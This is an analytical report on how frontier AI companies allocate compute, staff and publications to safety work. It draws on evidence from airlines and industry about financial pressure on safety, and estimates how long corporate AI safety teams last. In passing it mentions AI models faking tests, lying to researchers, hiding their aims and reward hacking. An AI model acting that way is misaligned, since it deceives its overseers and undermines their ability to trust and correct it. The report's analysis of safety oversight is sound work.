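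The wording also allowed the promise to shrink in relative terms. "Secured to date" fixed the amount in July 2023, so its share of OpenAI's compute would fall as the total grew:

share = 20% / G

where G is the number of times larger the total has become. OpenAI has since put its computing capacity at about 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. Suppose that "secured to date" meant the 0.2 gigawatts, and that OpenAI set aside a fifth of it, 0.04 gigawatts, every year.

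| Year | OpenAI's capacity (GW) | Share if safety gets a fixed 0.04 GW | Capacity needed for a constant 20% (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 20% | 0.04 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 6.7% | 0.12 |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 2.1% | 0.38 |

OpenAI could therefore have kept its promise while giving safety research about 2% of its capacity. The true figures would differ somewhat, because OpenAI may have counted chips it had ordered but not yet received. Newer chips also do more calculations per watt, so safety research's share of all calculations would have fallen faster than the table shows.

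Safety research can grow even as its share of computing power falls. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 0.04 gigawatts would run nearly 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which is a very large supply for one research team. The share matters more when the research has to keep up with the models. If testing a new model takes 1% of the compute used to train it, testing needs ten times as much compute whenever training does.

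Altman restated the promise in August 2024, writing that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company, "as we said last July". This version was in one respect far more generous than the original, because a constant 20% would have come to 0.38 gigawatts in 2025. But the original promise was for research on controlling AI systems smarter than people, while "safety efforts" can include filters, monitoring and product testing, which OpenAI needs anyway to run its business. OpenAI does not appear to have published the figures that outsiders would need to check whether it kept either version of the promise.

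In August 2026, OpenAI again gave a figure of about 20%, this time for the extra compute used by the monitoring it introduced after the Hugging Face attack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If a task uses 100 units of compute and monitoring adds 20, monitoring takes a sixth of the new total, or about 17%. If OpenAI monitors only half of its work this way, the share falls to 9%. A company could count all of this compute towards a general safety pledge without running any additional alignment experiments.

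### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic reported that 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026 went to safety work, such as alignment, interpretability and evaluations (Infobae, *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo*, 2026). For research carried out by AI agents, the share was 12%.

Reporters differed on whether the figures were shares of all Anthropic's compute or only of its research compute. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote that 6% to 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went to "safety monitoring". Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, described safety work as a share of the compute used for AI research, as did Infobae. If research and internal use take about two-thirds of Anthropic's compute, as Tom's Hardware estimates, 6%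 of research compute is about 4% of the company's total.

That percentage implies a cost of roughly $360 million for the first half of 2026 (6% of $5.93 billion). The estimate is loose because it applies a figure from one week in July to the previous six months and assumes that Anthropic and Tom's Hardware mean the same thing by research. It also leaves out salaries. The amount is still large for the field. The *State of AI Report 2025*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, put the combined 2025 budgets of 11 leading American AI safety organisations at about $133 million.

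At 6%, safety looks like a modest share of Anthropic's spending. Yoshua Bengio and other prominent AI researchers argued in *Science* in 2024 that large AI companies should devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use, which is more than five times Anthropic's share.

The 6% figure probably understates the effort. Soni reports that when work advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted its compute as capability work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds the company's caveat that some safety research depends more on people than on chips. A researcher who spends a month working out why a model lied may use almost no compute, while a single large training run can use more than all safety projects combined.

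One week is also a small sample. Suppose safety work uses 6 of every 100 units of research compute, and a training run uses 40. If the run ends and Anthropic uses those 40 units to serve customers, safety's share of research compute rises to 10% without any more safety work. With a yearly average, it would be harder to distort the figure through the choice of period.

Anthropic did not promise a minimum share for safety. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that Anthropic expects the numbers to shift if companies coordinate on slowing down, and that its planned embedded evaluators will monitor them. This is better than a company checking its own numbers, provided the evaluators can see how Anthropic classified each job.

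*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that all AI companies disclose how they use their compute and that independent auditors check the figures. In its example, a company uses 64% of its compute for research that makes models more capable, 19% to serve customers, 4% for safeguard classifiers and 4% for other research, including safety. Most of the rest is idle. Safety research would then be at most about 6% of the company's research compute, in line with Anthropic's figure. If the classifiers also count as safety work, safety's share of all compute rises from at most 4% to at most 8%.

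The proposal would then cap capability research and move the freed compute elsewhere. In one version the cap is 20%, and other research rises from 4% to 11%. But most of the freed compute goes to customers, whose share rises from 19% to 51%. The company would do research more slowly but have more compute to sell, which makes the proposal more commercially attractive than an ordinary pause.

In the longer version, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that companies determined to cheat could defeat the basic auditing method, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of total compute, the method would be accurate enough to enforce a 20% cap on capability research, but not to check whether safety research receives 4%.

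### Who counts as safety staff

Headcounts include safety work that needs little computing power, but developers rarely publish them. Suppose a company has 2,000 technical staff, of whom 40 research alignment, 60 test for dangerous capabilities, 150 build filters against misuse and 250 protect its computers from intruders. It could truthfully say that 2% of its technical staff work on safety if it counted only the alignment researchers, or 25% if it counted all four groups.

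The available figures use different definitions and mostly come from outsiders:

- **xAI:** The Washington Post reported in February 2026 that its AI safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025, compared with dozens on similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals.
- **OpenAI:** Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher there, estimated in 2024 that about 30 people had worked on the safety of future, highly capable AI, and that about 16 remained. He left out most of the people who protect current products from misuse.
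- **Google DeepMind:** Its AGI safety and alignment team said in August 2024 that it had grown by 39% the previous year and by another 37% so far that year. This means it nearly doubled, but a team of 10 and a team of 100 could both report the same growth.

Anthropic and Meta do not appear to have published comparable counts for 2025 or 2026. Stephen McAleese, an independent researcher, estimated in 2025 that about 600 people in the whole field worked full-time on technical AI safety and another 500 on related work such as policy. He included nonprofits and universities as well as company teams.

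In August 2026, Anthropic decided to move about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Better security helps outsiders as well as Anthropic, but reliability work mostly keeps Claude running for customers, and privacy work protects their data. Depending on the definition of safety staff, such a move could raise the count by about 150 even if Anthropic added no alignment researchers. It did take engineers away from building products Anthropic could sell.

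Safety staff will become harder to count as companies embed them in research teams. If an engineer spends part of the week stopping a model from faking tests and the rest making it faster, the company decides how much of that time to report as safety work.

### What companies publish

Published papers are easier to count than staff. In 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published since January 2022 into nine approaches to safety. Most dealt with subjects like improving human feedback, interpretability and testing. Few or none dealt with systems that are safe by design, or with the risks that arise when many AI agents interact.

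Strauss and colleagues later included work on AI products already in use. They examined generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025 by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities:

1. They collected 9,439 papers from OpenAlex, a public database, and from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites.
2. They used an OpenAI model to help pick out the 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, and sorted these into eight categories.
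3. They divided the credit by author, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half an OpenAI paper.
4. They separately searched all the titles and abstracts for words linked to particular risks, such as "clinician", "phishing" and "sycophancy".

Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. The companies' most cited safety work was on alignment and testing, while universities did most of the influential work on ethics and bias. The researchers also used two AI models to estimate what share of the testing papers dealt substantively with systems in use. The estimates were between 15% and 35%, and the share was about the same for companies and universities.

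The 16% figure depends on a broad definition of safety research. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a research project at Georgetown University, found that about 2% of papers across all of AI were about safety. Counting papers also gives one person's week of work the same weight as a large team's two years of work. Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, in which companies report a new model's safety test results, so they missed one of the main places where companies admit to faults.

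### Whether companies avoid awkward findings

Strauss and colleagues did not directly test their claim that companies avoid research that could hurt their products, but their keyword counts allow a rough check. If companies avoid embarrassing subjects, they should publish less than universities about invented facts and flattery. This table converts the counts into rates, with the number of papers in brackets:

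| Subject | Companies, per 1,000 generative AI papers | Universities, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 15.7 (24) | 7.8 (28) |
| Medicine | 5.9 (9) | 14.8 (53) |
| Finance | 5.9 (9) | 10.1 (36) |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 5.2 (8) | 14.8 (53) |
| Audits, standards and disclosure | 4.6 (7) | 4.2 (15) |
| Flattery, persuasion, addiction and reward hacking | 3.9 (6) | 4.5 (16) |
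| Advertising and hiring | 3.3 (5) | 4.5 (16) |
| Copyright | 1.3 (2) | 0.8 (3) |

Companies published about accuracy at twice the universities' rate, even though invented facts are among the most embarrassing faults a chatbot can have. Customers also pay to have this fault fixed. The rates were close on flattery and related subjects. Companies fell furthest behind on misinformation, which mostly harms outsiders, and on medicine. The gap in medicine may have nothing to do with fear of bad publicity, since universities often have medical schools.

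With so few papers, only the largest differences deserve much weight. But the table fits deliberate avoidance less well than it fits a simpler explanation, which is that companies study what their customers complain about and neglect many other harms for much the same reasons as universities do. Strauss and colleagues offer a second explanation, that many safety researchers care most about catastrophes caused by future AI.

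Keyword counts miss research that a company completed but didn't publish. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules for publishing. One current researcher told the newspaper that they could not imagine the company now releasing its papers on the transformer, the design behind modern language models. A current employee said the company had blocked a paper showing that its Gemini model was less capable or less safe than rivals, and another on weaknesses in ChatGPT because publishing it might have looked hostile. A person close to the company replied that it routinely published research on security flaws.

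AI companies do sometimes publish findings that reflect badly on their own products. In March 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a four-week experiment with nearly 1,000 users of ChatGPT, OpenAI's main product. People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. Strauss and colleagues found no paper on addiction or on relationships with chatbots, so their keyword search may have missed this one. Outsiders can't know how many other unfavorable results OpenAI held back.

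### When safety research becomes a compute bill

AI agents may soon do much of the safety research, which would change what it costs and what it competes with. In April 2026 Anthropic gave nine Claude agents an open-ended safety research problem. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their results in a forum. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, they recovered 97% of the performance gap on the problem, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of compute. Two human researchers recovered 23% in a week.

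The performance gap is the distance between a simple method's score and the best score that researchers think possible:

gap recovered = (new score − simple method's score) / (best possible score − simple method's score)

If the simple method scores 60 and the best possible score is 80 (invented numbers), recovering 97% of the gap means scoring 79.4, and recovering 23% means scoring 64.6.

If each researcher costs Anthropic $500,000 a year in pay and other expenses, a week of two people's time costs about $19,000, nearly the same as the agents' compute. For each percentage point of the gap, the agents cost about $190 and the people about $840. This comparison overstates the agents' advantage, because they worked for 800 hours and two people working normal weeks would have worked for about 80. The task also had a score to aim for, which many alignment problems lack. For example, nobody has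 a reliable score for whether a model is hiding its aims.

If the method works more widely, a safety team could grow by running more agents instead of hiring. Headcount would then be a poor measure of how much safety work gets done. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time. If 12% of them worked on safety, in line with safety's share of compute in July, that would be 3,600 agents, six times McAleese's estimate of the number of technical safety researchers worldwide. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose tracking the share of AI research spending that goes to capital, such as compute, rather than to people. They also want to know whether automation speeds up capabilities work more than safety work.

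Those agents would need the same chips as paying customers. Anthropic says it treats compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and customers want more than it can supply. In the first half of 2026, it earned about $6.80 in revenue for every dollar it spent serving paying customers. At that rate, the $18,000 of compute in the April experiment could have brought in about $123,000 in sales. That rate is an average, and the next customer might have paid less. Still, while chips are scarce, the real cost of automated safety research is clearly well above the compute bill. Human researchers also use compute for their experiments, but not for their own thinking.

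Capability researchers would also want the chips used for safety work, and they could promise a better model to sell. A manager can halve the compute for a group of AI agents with one decision and without changing anyone's job title, whereas cutting a team of twenty people means reassigning or dismissing them, which their colleagues will notice. The compute cut would show up in the company's records, so embedded evaluators could catch it if they had access to those records and knew how much the agents had used before.

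## What financial pressure does to safety in other industries

Frontier developers are too young, and publish too little about their safety spending, for anyone to measure how it changes when money gets tight. Economists have more data on airlines, factories and mines, where accidents are frequent enough to analyze statistically. They mostly find that safety gets worse when a company is short of cash. But it can also get worse in a boom, which may be closer to the situation of the leading AI companies.

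### Airline profits and accidents

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, compared the accident records of 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 with their operating margins, the share of revenue left after operating costs. She used each airline's margin from the year before, because an accident can itself reduce profits. Her model is

expected accidents = departures × exp(b × last year's margin + other factors)

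The other factors include the calendar year, the average length of flights and the airline's experience. Rose estimated b at −0.969. An airline whose margin rose by 7.6 percentage points (one standard deviation, a typical difference in her data) could therefore expect about 7.4% fewer accidents. At the average rate of the early 1980s, that would be a drop from 3.42 accidents per million departures to 3.17.

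If profits had no effect, a link this strong would still appear by chance about 7% of the time, so the basic result is weak evidence on its own. The link became stronger and its estimate more precise when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years. This makes it harder to attribute the link solely to good managers producing both profits and safety.

The link was clearest among small airlines, where the same rise in margin was associated with roughly 15% to 20% fewer accidents. Rose found no clear link among the six largest. The study's main weakness is that she couldn't observe safety spending, so her data don't show what, if anything, the struggling airlines cut.

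### Cash shortages and injuries at work

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched injury records from 25,380 US workplaces with the accounts of the companies that owned them, from 2002 to 2009. When a company's debt rose by about 22% of its assets, injuries at its workplaces were 5.6% higher the following year. Debt in later years wasn't linked to current injuries, which suggests that the injuries weren't causing the debt.

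The evidence on cash was less consistent. Companies with more cash had fewer injuries, but the link disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time. They therefore looked at three events that changed how much cash companies had for reasons unrelated to safety. For each event they paired affected workplaces with similar unaffected ones and calculated

effect = change in injury rate at affected workplaces − change at the others

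The table gives the effect they estimated for a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow.

| Event | Affected workplaces | Effect on injuries | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 2004 tax holiday on foreign profits that companies brought home | Those of companies with foreign profits | 8.7% fewer | The companies may have differed in ways the data don't record |
| The credit crisis of 2007–08 | Those of companies with a lot of debt falling due | 11.9% more | Injury trends already differed before the crisis |
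| Changes in oil prices, 2002–09 | Non-oil workplaces of oil companies | 8.4% fewer when cash flow rose | Only 150 workplaces, belonging to 19 companies |

The actual events had smaller effects than this. The tax holiday, for example, reduced injuries by only about 2.4%. None of the three comparisons is conclusive, but Cohn and Wardlaw reasonably argue that one hidden cause is unlikely to explain all three, since the events mostly affected different companies.

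Filer and Golbe found in 2003 that companies with more debt committed fewer safety violations. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that the study was small and that it counted violations, when a company can cut safety spending in ways that hurt workers without breaking a rule. A later study, *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023), supports Cohn and Wardlaw. It found that workplace safety got worse when companies broke the terms of their loans and creditors pressed them to cut costs.

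Safety is easy to cut because its benefits arrive slowly and are hard to measure. Cohn and Wardlaw also found that companies generally don't track what they spend on it.

### Companies that only just reach their targets

Even companies that aren't in trouble can feel financial pressure. Madsen, a researcher at Brigham Young University, compared the profits of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 with the airlines' own targets. According to BYU News, an accident became 7% less likely for every 10% that an airline's results were above or below its target. Airlines close to their targets were therefore the most likely to have an accident. This conflicts with Rose's model, in which accidents keep rising as profits fall.

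Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, found a similar pattern in companies trying to satisfy the stock market. If analysts expect a company to earn $1.00 a share and it is heading for 99 cents, its managers can reach the forecast by postponing some training and asking for more overtime. These measures wouldn't close the gap if the company were heading for 80 cents, and it wouldn't need them at $1.20. Caskey and Ozel therefore compared companies that met or just beat the forecast with companies that missed it or beat it comfortably.

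The researchers' own article, *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (MEC&F Expert Engineers, 2017), reports a sample of 868 companies and 35,350 yearly workplace records. Injury rates were 5% to 15% higher when a company met or just beat its earnings forecast. OHS Insider gives the rates as about one injured worker in 24, compared with one in 27. The higher rates came with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending, as the explanation predicts. But earnings pressure may not be the cause, because a rush of orders could lead to both the overtime that injures workers and the sales that meet the forecast.

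Attention from analysts may also improve safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found fewer injuries at companies that more analysts followed, especially where internal governance was weak. Managers at these companies were also more likely to discuss safety on earnings calls. This is a correlation too, but it fits with Caskey and Ozel's result if scrutiny improves safety and pressure to meet quarterly targets harms it. A newly listed company like Anthropic faces both the scrutiny and the targets.

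### Safety in a boom

*Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) found that injury rates and breaches of safety rules at US metal mines rose substantially when world metal prices rose. The study used short-term price movements, which a single mine can do little to influence. If a shortage of money makes companies less safe, we would expect the opposite result, with mines becoming safer as prices rose.

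The reason is that stopping work costs more when the product is worth more. Suppose a mine must close a tunnel for a day to repair its roof and loses $100,000 of ore. If the price doubles, the mine has more cash for repairs, but the same closure costs $200,000. Charles and colleagues found that changes that only added to a mine's cash reduced injuries, but in a boom the higher cost of stopping outweighed the benefit of extra cash. Their evidence comes from short-term price changes in one industry, and a longer boom might give mines time to buy safer equipment.

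This result probably applies to Anthropic better than the studies of cash shortages do. Anthropic is short of chips rather than cash, so delays and safety research cost it more in lost sales than they would in a slump. OpenAI has heavy losses and has had difficulty finishing a funding round, so it may face both kinds of pressure.

### What a share listing does to research

*Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) studies what happens to a company's research after it sells shares to the public. Comparing the company's patents before and after the listing can make going public look worse for research than it is, because companies often list just after a breakthrough, and their next inventions would probably have been less impressive anyway.

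Bernstein therefore compared companies that completed a listing with companies that filed for one and withdrew. This isn't enough either, because companies with better prospects may be more likely to list. So he used the movement of the Nasdaq stock index in the two months after each company filed, because a fall in the market leads some companies to withdraw but has little to do with the quality of their research.

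In an example with invented numbers, three equally common types of company would score 3, 2 and 1 for research quality if they stayed private, and going public lowers any company's score by 0.6.

| Type of company | If the Nasdaq rises | If the Nasdaq falls |
|---|---|---|
| Strong: lists whatever happens | Lists, scores 2.4 | Lists, scores 2.4 |
| Middling: lists only in a rising market | Lists, scores 1.4 | Stays private, scores 2 |
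| Weak: withdraws whatever happens | Stays private, scores 1 | Stays private, scores 1 |
| Average score | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Share that list | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Listed companies average 2.07 and private ones 1.33, so a simple comparison makes listing look good for research. Bernstein's method compares the two columns instead:

effect of listing = (1.6 − 1.8) / (2/3 − 1/3) = −0.6

This recovers the true effect, because only the middling companies behave differently in the two markets.

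Bernstein's data covered 1,488 completed and 323 withdrawn listings from 1985 to 2003. He measured a patent's quality by how often later patents cited it, relative to other patents of the same year and technology. In his 2011 working version, listing reduced this measure by about 44%, while a simple comparison showed almost no difference. The number of patents didn't clearly change. Andrews (2013), in an article for Stanford's business school, reports that the fall was about 40% in a later version. Inventors at newly listed companies were about 18% more likely to leave, and the quality of patents by those who stayed fell by 48%. The companies partly made up for this by hiring new inventors and buying other companies' technology.

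The method fails if a falling market also affects research in some other way, for instance by making it harder to raise private money. This is a concern because 95 of the 323 withdrawals came in 2000, when the dot-com bubble burst. Bernstein compared companies that filed in the same year, which reduces the problem. He also found that market movements just after a company made its decision didn't predict the quality of its later research.

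His estimate applies only to companies that a weak market would have deterred from listing. Anthropic may not be one of them, since it priced its shares above the planned range. OpenAI may be a closer match because it has already postponed its listing. *Going Public* (2015), another study of listings, predicts that newly listed companies will introduce more innovations but fewer breakthroughs, which is consistent with Bernstein's view of the kind of research that suffers.

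Bernstein also found a smaller drop in quality where the chief executive chaired the board and so had more protection from shareholders. Anthropic's founders hold a majority of the general vote, which might protect its managers in a similar way. A fall in one company's research isn't always a loss to society, since, as Bernstein points out, inventors who leave may start new companies.

### Airlines after deregulation

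Until 1978 the US government controlled airline fares and routes, so airlines competed mainly on service. When it stopped, some people feared that price competition would lead airlines to cut back on safety, which passengers can't easily see (Rose later reviewed the evidence). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still set safety standards and inspected airlines.

Rose's accident data show no increase in risk after 1978. She suggests that FAA inspections may also explain why the largest airlines' accident rates didn't follow their profits, since strict enforcement would leave them less room to cut back on safety. But large airlines could also borrow more easily in a bad year, and aircraft were becoming safer throughout the period. The case shows that safety can improve during fierce price competition under strict rules, but not how much the rules contributed, because no US airline operated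 without them.

### What carries over to AI companies

These studies depend on large numbers of accidents. The airlines Rose studied had nearly 1,000. If five frontier developers had accidents as often as those airlines did, they would have about 34 in five years. A 7.4% change in that total would be two or three accidents, while chance alone would typically move it by about six. Financial pressure could therefore be making AI companies less safe by as much as it did airlines, and nobody would be able to tell from the number of accidents.

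AI incidents are also harder to count than plane crashes, which have a fixed definition and are difficult to hide. AI incidents are more like the near-misses that airlines report to the FAA. Rose found that the largest airlines reported more near-misses when they were more profitable, but warned that careful airlines may simply report more. Likewise, a frontier developer that discloses many incidents could be more careful than one that discloses few.

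Employers know who their injured workers are and pay part of the cost. Cohn and Wardlaw roughly estimate that each injury costs a company $99,000, yet companies seem to have allowed more injuries when they were short of cash. An AI developer pays much less of the cost when its model harms a stranger, so it has even less reason to protect spending on preventing such harm in a bad quarter. It also writes many of its own safety rules, so it can cut safety spending more freely than the large airlines could under FAA inspection.

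Bernstein measured the originality and influence of research, and the patents he studied weren't specifically about safety. If his result applies to AI companies, going public would threaten exploratory alignment research more than filters or routine testing, because exploratory work has uncertain results that are hard to explain to investors. A company might publish as many safety papers as before but choose less ambitious questions, and counting its papers wouldn't reveal the change.

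## How long safety teams last

Between November 2022 and early 2026, Twitter, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI closed or split up at least seven teams that worked on AI safety or ethics. An eighth closure, of OpenAI's Preparedness team in July 2026, is disputed. Some teams lasted less than a year and a half, and others more than four years. In most cases the company moved the people and at least some of the work to other teams.

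### OpenAI's teams

In July 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team meant to find ways to control AI systems that Fortune (2024) described as more capable than all humans combined. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned the following May. Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* that Leike publicly criticized the company when he resigned. OpenAI dissolved the team within days, saying it was integrating the work more deeply into its other research. John Schulman, a co-founder, took over alignment but left for Anthropic three months later.

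The AGI Readiness team advised on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. In October 2024 its senior adviser, Miles Brundage, announced that he was leaving and that OpenAI was breaking up the team. The team's economists went to the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, but Brundage did not say where the others would go, according to Fortune (2024). He told colleagues that some projects would move to Mission Alignment, a team OpenAI had created a month earlier.

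Mission Alignment didn't last long either. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had moved the team's seven employees elsewhere and given its leader, Joshua Achiam, the title of chief futurist. Any project that Mission Alignment took over from AGI Readiness had therefore lost its team twice in about 15 months. OpenAI described the change as routine for a fast-moving company. Mission Alignment promoted OpenAI's stated aim of making AGI benefit everyone, while Superalignment did technical research, though Gizmodo suggests that Mission Alignment was Superalignment's successor.

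OpenAI and the Financial Times disagree about whether OpenAI's Preparedness team, founded in October 2023, has closed. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*.

OpenAI's Preparedness team had already been through a long period of uncertainty. Its second head, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, gave up the job in spring 2025 to do hands-on work on healthcare. OpenAI advertised for a new head that December and hired Dylan Scandinaro in February 2026. If a safety unit must have its own head, Preparedness may not have counted as one for most of a year, without anyone announcing its closure.

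OpenAI kept other safety teams throughout. Zico Kolter, a board member who oversees safety, testified about them in 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. About 200 people worked on safety there, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. Kolter listed the Safety Systems, Preparedness, alignment and model policy teams, and others that carry out investigations. He said other teams were doing some of the research that had belonged to Superalignment and AGI Readiness, so it is unclear how much of that research OpenAI dropped.

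Some safety functions depend on one person. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit*, Chloé Bakalar, who left in the summer of 2026 after less than a year, was reportedly OpenAI's only dedicated ethicist. A count of closed teams would not include her departure, even if nobody took over her work.

### Teams at other companies

Twitter's machine-learning ethics team studied whether the site's algorithms treated people fairly. It found, for example, that the site's photo-cropping tool favoured white people over black people. Elon Musk laid off almost the whole team in November 2022, a week after he bought the company, along with about half of Twitter's other staff.

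Microsoft's Ethics and Society team helped product designers apply the company's principles for responsible AI. It had about 30 members in 2020. Microsoft cut it to about seven in October 2022 and closed it in March 2023, during a round of 10,000 layoffs. In a recording that journalists obtained, a Microsoft executive told the team in October 2022 that there was heavy pressure from the company's leaders to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the rules, and said it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI across the company.

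Meta split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023. Most members moved to its generative AI product group, and others moved to AI infrastructure. The company said this would bring them closer to product development. OpenAI gave much the same reason for dissolving its Superalignment team six months later.

Google's Ethical AI team is harder to classify. It lost both its leaders, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, between December 2020 and February 2021, and Google put it under a new executive. But the team still had researchers a year later. A separate Google team, Responsible Innovation, checked new projects against the company's AI principles until Google split it up in January 2024.

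In June 2026 Meta hired the founders and staff of Virtue AI, a start-up that tests AI systems for weaknesses. It let them go about four months later, saying the arrangement "didn't work out as planned", according to People Matters' *Meta hired an AI safety team*. Two of the three founders were to report to one executive and the third to another, so the group probably never formed one unit, and its departure doesn't fit easily into a list of team closures.

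A Google team of about 90 people working on AI responsibility moved from DeepMind to the global affairs organisation, with its staff intact, in a reorganisation planned for early September. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that some employees feared the team would be less independent and less able to spot risks in new models. The team is separate from DeepMind's AGI safety team, which does technical research.

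xAI has published no founding or closing date for its very small safety team. A former employee told The Verge in February 2026 that safety was a "dead org" at the company. A team can evidently shrink to almost nothing without closing.

### The units and their dates

The end dates below include the last dated sign of activity for teams with no known closure.

| Unit | Start | End or last sign of activity | Size | Company's reason for the change | Where the work and people went |
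|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Ethical AI | 2017 | Active in February 2022 | About a dozen | Reorganisation of responsible AI work | New management; several members left |
| Microsoft AI red team | 2018 | Active in January 2025 | Not published | No closure known | Still attacking Microsoft's own AI products to find faults |
| Google DeepMind AGI safety | By September 2018 | Active in April 2025 | Not published | No closure known | Still doing technical research |
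| Google Responsible Innovation | By December 2018 | Split up, January 2024 | Not published | Reorganisation | Mostly to trust and safety |
| Microsoft Ethics and Society | By 2019 | Closed, March 2023 | About 30, later 7 | Layoffs and reorganisation | Some people to product teams; rule-writing stayed in a central office |
| Meta Responsible AI | 2019 | Split up, November 2023 | Not published | To be closer to products | Generative AI and infrastructure |
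| Twitter machine-learning ethics | By February 2021 | Closed, November 2022 | Fewer than 20 | Company-wide layoffs | Almost everyone left |
| OpenAI Safety Systems | 2023 | Active in July 2026 | More than 80 in 2024 | Merger with research | Now under the vice-president of research and safety |
| OpenAI Superalignment | July 2023 | Closed, May 2024 | Not published | Integration with research | Other research teams; both leaders left |
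| OpenAI Preparedness | October 2023 | Reported closed, July 2026; OpenAI denies it | Not published | Integration with model development | Divided by type of risk |
| Anthropic Alignment Stress-Testing | January 2024 | Active in November 2025 | Not published | No closure known | Still testing whether Anthropic's safety methods fail |
| OpenAI AGI Readiness | Not published | Closed, October 2024 | Not published | None published in detail | Chief economist, Mission Alignment and other teams |
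| OpenAI Mission Alignment | September 2024 | Closed, early 2026 | 7 | Routine reorganisation | Other teams |

Anthropic has other alignment teams, including one for interpretability. This section uses the stress-testing team to represent them because it has a clear founding date.

### Estimating a typical lifetime

The simplest estimate of how long safety teams last is 34 months, the average for the seven closed teams with usable dates, counting Preparedness. This is too low because it leaves out every team that survived.

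A team that still exists is a censored observation, meaning that its full lifespan is not yet known. Anthropic's stress-testing team, for instance, lasted at least 22 months, from January 2024 to November 2025. Recording it as having ended at 22 months would be wrong, but leaving it out would discard the fact that it lasted that long.

The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, counts such a team as surviving until it was last seen and then drops it from later steps. Each time a team closes, the estimated share of teams that survive changes as follows:

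new share = old share × (1 − 1 / n)

where n is the number of teams still under observation just before the closure. The calculation uses the 12 teams with known starting dates, which excludes AGI Readiness. If only the year is known, it assumes the team started in the middle of that year. "By" dates count as starting dates, so some older teams really lasted longer than the calculation assumes.

| Months after founding | Closure | n | Share surviving if Preparedness ended | Share surviving if Preparedness continues |
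|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Superalignment | 12 | 92% | 92% |
| 16 | Mission Alignment | 11 | 83% | 83% |
| 21 | Twitter machine-learning ethics | 10 | 75% | 75% |
| 33 | Preparedness (disputed) | 8 | 66% | 75% |
| 44 | Microsoft Ethics and Society | 6 | 55% | 63% |
| 52 | Meta Responsible AI | 5 | 44% | 50% |
| 61 | Google Responsible Innovation | 3 | 29% | 33% |

For example, nine teams remained after the closure at Twitter. Anthropic's team then dropped out of the count at 22 months, leaving eight. If Preparedness closed at 33 months, seven of the eight survived past that point, so the surviving share fell from 75% to 66%. If Preparedness continues, it is another censored observation, last seen at 34 months, when OpenAI issued its denial. Extending its observation period to December 2026 wouldn't change any figure in the table.

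If Preparedness ended, the estimated median lifetime of a safety team is 52 months, meaning that half the teams have closed by then. If Preparedness continues, the estimated share of teams still open falls to exactly 50% at 52 months and stays there until 61 months. The dispute over whether it ended matters more for the estimated chance of a team lasting three years, which is 66% if Preparedness ended and 75% if it continues.

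Neither figure is precise. With so few teams, a standard 95% confidence interval for the 66% runs from about 32% to 86%. The median also depends on how borderline cases are classified. It falls to 44 months if AGI Readiness lasted less than 21 months, the Virtue AI group counts as a closed team, and Preparedness ended. With the same assumptions about the first two teams, it is 52 months if Preparedness continues.

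OpenAI's record is much worse than that of the other companies. Two of its four teams in the calculation closed within 16 months, and leaving out AGI Readiness may make its record look better than it is. Among the eight teams at other companies, the first closure came at 21 months, and the estimated share surviving didn't fall below half until 61 months.

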